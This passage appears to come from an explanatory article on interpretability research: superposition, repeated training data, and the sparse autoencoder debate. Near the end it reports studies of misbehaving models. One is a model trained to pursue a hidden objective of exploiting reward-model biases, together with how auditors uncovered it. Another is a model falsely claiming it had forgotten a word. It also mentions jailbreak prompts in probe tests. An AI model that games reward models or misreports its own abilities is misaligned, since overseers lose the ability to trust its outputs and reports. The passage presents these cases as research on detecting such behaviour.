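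An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, while very few or very many did little. For an 800-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, which made it perform like a model with 340 to 400 million parameters. Where the damage peaked, the model's loss on the repeated text was approaching zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can just about memorise this much repeated text, but has to use much of its capacity to do so. A smaller sample would take up little capacity, and a larger one would be too big to memorise.

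The repeated training data most damaged the models' ability to copy text. The team measured this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, the most harmful number of repeats cut the models' effective size by up to a factor of 3 on this task, but by at most a factor of 1.15 on ordinary text. In the worst cases, extra copies of the paragraph did not improve the predictions. The models also scored worse on a test for induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. On average, this drop was equivalent to shrinking the model by a factor of 1.47.

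These results fit the toy-model picture, in which memorised examples displace more general mechanisms. The evidence is indirect, because the study links repeated data to weaker induction heads but doesn't identify stored examples inside the language models or show that they compete with induction heads for the same space.

Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that repeating data twice could noticeably harm a model the size of GPT-3, but they fixed training at 100 billion tokens and expected less harm with longer training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that repetition harms larger models more, and that the harm grows faster than the number of repeats. It found no harmless range at high repetition, but this contradicts the 2022 study less than it seems to, because more repeats in that study always meant a smaller sample and therefore less to memorise.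 The newer study also found that models still learn something from repeated tokens, even as those tokens add to overfitting.

### How well superposition explains real networks

Some evidence suggests that the toy models resemble real ones. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with 40 neurons, many neurons responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to several others. Real language models have similar neurons, whose strong activations make sense but whose weak ones are a jumble.

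Olah also looked for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. He calculated a version of dimensionality for every training image. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they tended to be odd-looking digits. Hobbhahn reproduced this as well. This is promising, but an odd image might stand out in the network's activations whether or not the network has memorised it.

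Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear, because there are other ways to get them. Shi and colleagues describe several:

- **Rotation.** Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although nothing overlaps.
- **Chance.** Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights can still put several features on one neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there.
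- **Reading too much into examples.** Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns in the inputs that most activate random directions about as often as in those that most activate trained neurons.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that the usual measures of polysemanticity don't distinguish neurons with several meanings from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks might just be detecting the word "bank".

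The chance explanation matters most for deciding what to do about polysemantic neurons. If these neurons come from a shortage of space, removing them should reduce performance. If they come from unlucky starting weights, a different way of training might remove them without that loss. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

A separate objection is to the assumption that every feature is a single direction. According to the same survey, Engels and colleagues found concepts in language models that span several dimensions, and other researchers have found quantities that vary along curves. A list of single directions would therefore miss part of what a model represents, and nobody yet knows how large that part is. Superposition is still possible, since these larger structures could overlap too.

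### From overlap to a scaling law

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy model to study why loss falls as a power law when models grow, connecting it to Henighan's earlier work on scaling laws. They made the i-th most common feature appear with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and used weight decay to control how much superposition the model learned.

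With little superposition, a model of width m stores the m most common features and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. It follows a power law only because the feature frequencies do, and it falls as 1/m^(α−1) when their exponent α is above 1.

With strong superposition, the model represents nearly all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. An active feature causes an error in another feature proportional to the square of their dot product. For random directions in m dimensions, this square averages 1/m, because the m squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. The loss should therefore be proportional to 1/m as long as the feature frequencies aren't too uneven. If they are very uneven, the exponent of 1/m rises from 1 to about 2(α−1).

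Liu and colleagues also checked four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and used the rows of the final layer, which turns activations into token probabilities, as the feature directions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on model size, the loss fell as a power of 1/m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Converting the Chinchilla scaling law from parameters to width gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

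Both exponents are close to 1, though each is about two error bars below it. The match also depends on including the constant in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues fit without a constant and got an exponent of 0.076, which would become only about 0.19 under the same conversion.

Agreement on an exponent is fairly weak evidence for a mechanism, because many processes could produce an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues point out that the check uses tokens as a proxy for features and covers only the final layer, not the intermediate layers where most of the computation happens. Wider models in these families are also usually deeper, so some of the improvement could come from the additional layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts in a well-proportioned model.

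A stronger test would change the width or the feature frequencies while holding the rest of the model fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted from the overlaps. The theory also implies that extra width should stop helping once a model is as wide as the number of features it needs, because there would be no overlap left to reduce. If tokens were the only features, that would happen at a width equal to the vocabulary size, which is more than 50,000 for many models. Liu and colleagues expect that language may contain many more independent features, in which case the power law would continue to larger widths.

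## Sparse autoencoders in language models and the dispute over them

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret, but researchers would still need to find which directions to look at instead. Henighan's next project at Anthropic was a method for finding those directions from the activations alone, without a predefined list of features.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry i has two learned directions. The encoder uses the first, eᵢ, to compute how active the entry is. The decoder multiplies that activation by the second, dᵢ, and adds up the results:

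fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, x̂ is the reconstruction, and bᵢ and c are adjustable constants. Training minimises the average of this loss over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so pushes most entries to zero. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the entry's direction. Without it, training could keep the penalty near zero by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

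Five features stored as a pentagon in two dimensions show why the dictionary needs more entries than the layer has dimensions. Suppose only one feature is active, at full strength, and its direction is 72 degrees from the horizontal axis. The activations are then (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary containing only the two axes needs both entries, with a total activation of 1.26, while one containing all five directions needs a single entry, with an activation of 1. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is lower for the five-entry dictionary, which matches what the model stored. This advantage depends on features rarely being active together.

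The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate activations. For one feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, which is below the true value. This effect is called shrinkage, and the *Scaling Monosemanticity* team believes it significantly harms SAEs.

### Splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

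They had first tried to avoid superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. The reason can be seen in a simple case with one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

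The researchers left the transformer unchanged and trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neuron activations. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team repeated the procedure on a second transformer with different random starting weights, they found a matching feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first.

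These examples were hand-picked, so Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, also rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, across 162 features and neurons. The weaker activations matter because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if you only look at their strongest ones. He gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text and the feature's effect on the output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn couldn't even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

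The difference is very large, though it comes from one rater on the team. Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. Given a written explanation of a feature, a language model could tell 74% of the time which tokens the feature promoted, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

Interpretable features could still leave out much of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core results on another one-layer model, but more than half of his features hardly ever fired and pointed in nearly the same direction, which he couldn't interpret.

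According to the contributions statement, Henighan led the dictionary learning project, taking over from Tristan Hume, who had led an early version. The statement credits Trenton Bricken with first implementing SAEs and arguing for them. Henighan also helped build the software framework and produced the samples of the model's output when a feature is held at a high value.

### Up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

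A one-layer transformer is so limited that success there might mean little for a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on which Henighan is the last and corresponding author, applied SAEs to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where the team expected to find abstract features. They used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because it is smaller than the MLP layer and collects features spread over several earlier layers.

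The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so the team had to decide how to divide its compute between the two, as with language models. Henighan ran the scaling-law experiments with Jack Lindsey and Tom Conerly. The SAE's loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used this analysis to choose the length of the largest run. But a low loss is only a proxy for interpretable features, and the team says it's unclear whether the scaling laws capture what they care about.

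They trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features still in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Because of dead features, the largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many working features. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

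Many features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Others responded to pictures of a concept as well as text about it, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

Whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept depends largely on how common the concept is. The team tested this with elements, cities, animals and foods, checking 100 to 200 of each. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little under once in 12 million tokens. To include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need around a billion working features. This explains some large gaps in the dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every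 London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Combinations of broader features may still represent the others.

To test whether features affect behaviour, the team held them at chosen values while the model ran. In the best-known result, they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. The safety section, which Henighan coordinated, has a more useful result. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it claimed that it had, though a transformer can't do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the team set that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

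Steering experiments like this show that a feature can change the output, but they usually need values outside the feature's normal range, so they are weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength. The team also warns that a feature for deception doesn't show that a model is deceiving anyone, since a model has to represent lies to understand stories about them.

The missing features may be the hardest problem. The team thinks it has quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that extracting every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

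### From features to circuits

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used a related network called a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

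Ameisen and colleagues, a team of 27 that included Henighan, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k≤l} W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing the real MLPs with these predictions gives a "replacement model". In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. The test left out the easiest tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

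To study one prompt, the team copies the attention patterns from the original model and adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the result matches the original's output exactly. With attention held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activation times a weight. An attribution graph maps these contributions. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group them by hand.

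One graph traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect on the final word. This is good evidence that the model had candidate endings in advance, although the team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

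The method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of prompts, and even then it covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The original graphs also couldn't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Anthropic researchers later began to address this limitation.

The graph may also show the wrong steps. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that a transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps without changing the behaviour, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues had recognised that their replacement model could use different mechanisms from the original, and tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The results generally matched the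 graphs, with some deviations. In the "rabbit" case, the changed output supports the main claim but doesn't confirm every intermediate step on the graph.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of the open model Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples.

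The researchers expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier using a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training set.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations,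 so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

One reply is that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no simple feature for it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that an SAE that can't isolate such an important concept would still be a problem. Another Anthropic study, also led by Bricken, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biological misuse when it used each feature's highest activation in the prompt. The DeepMind team tried this too and found little benefit.

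A wider test also gave negative results for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets, including under difficult conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines, and that their results had become "substantially more negative" than in an earlier post. They also suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, which is a problem because much of the field's effort has gone into lowering it.

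The best argument for SAEs over probes is that probes need labelled examples of something the researcher already wants to find. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it then provides millions of features that nobody had to specify. In a few case studies, the Claude 3 Sonnet team built directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find features. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model. SAEs therefore have an advantage when examples are scarce, but the team says it remains to be seen whether this matters in practice.

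### Whether the features belong to the model

Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that SAE features are neither complete nor atomic. Larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and a feature in a large dictionary can often be broken into more general ones. In their example, a feature for Einstein splits into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

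The Anthropic papers contain evidence for both points. The 4-million and 34-million-feature dictionaries had a group of earthquake features that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary, and the smallest dictionary's single San Francisco feature became eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that there may be no correct number of features, and that a small dictionary could still usefully summarise a larger one. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs for exploring a model, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to certify that a model lacks some dangerous feature, because the answer could depend on the size of the dictionary.

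Heap and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features received automated interpretability ratings similar to those of features from trained models.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They got many features for single words, but couldn't make sense of most of the others. This conflicts less with Heap and colleagues' result than it seems to, because a random network still responds differently to different words. An SAE can therefore recover patterns in the text that the network did nothing to create, and automated ratings can give those features high scores. A feature's effect on the model's output is better evidence that it belongs to the trained model, because the SAE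 never sees that output during training. For example, the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens more likely. Heap and colleagues' result is thus a strong objection to interpretability scores, but a weaker one to features that researchers have tested by intervention.

### Finding problems nobody has labelled

SAEs are most promising in investigations where researchers don't know what they're looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

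Lindsey and colleagues later studied a model with this kind of objective, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. One feature represented the reward-model biases. It fired in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format. The model tended to add a rhyme about the task after writing a poem, and suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability of the added rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, mostly through a separate route that didn't involve those features. It would have been hard to distinguish the two cases from the model's behaviour alone.

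These successes still need comparison with simpler methods. In the auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. The DeepMind team used SAE features to find that only their harmless examples contained questions, which would have given their probes a shortcut. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

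After their results, Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority. They didn't think SAEs or transcoders were likely to transform the field, but they kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features, Google DeepMind researchers also worked with others from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode to replicate and extend attribution graphs.

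The two sides now disagree mainly about how much further work SAEs deserve, and less about the facts. The abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* already acknowledged that its features were incomplete and that the team had no rigorous way to check whether they faithfully capture the model's computations. The critics accept that SAEs find real structure and can suggest hypotheses. Defenders still lack an important task on which SAEs reliably beat probes, text search and other methods that take less compute.
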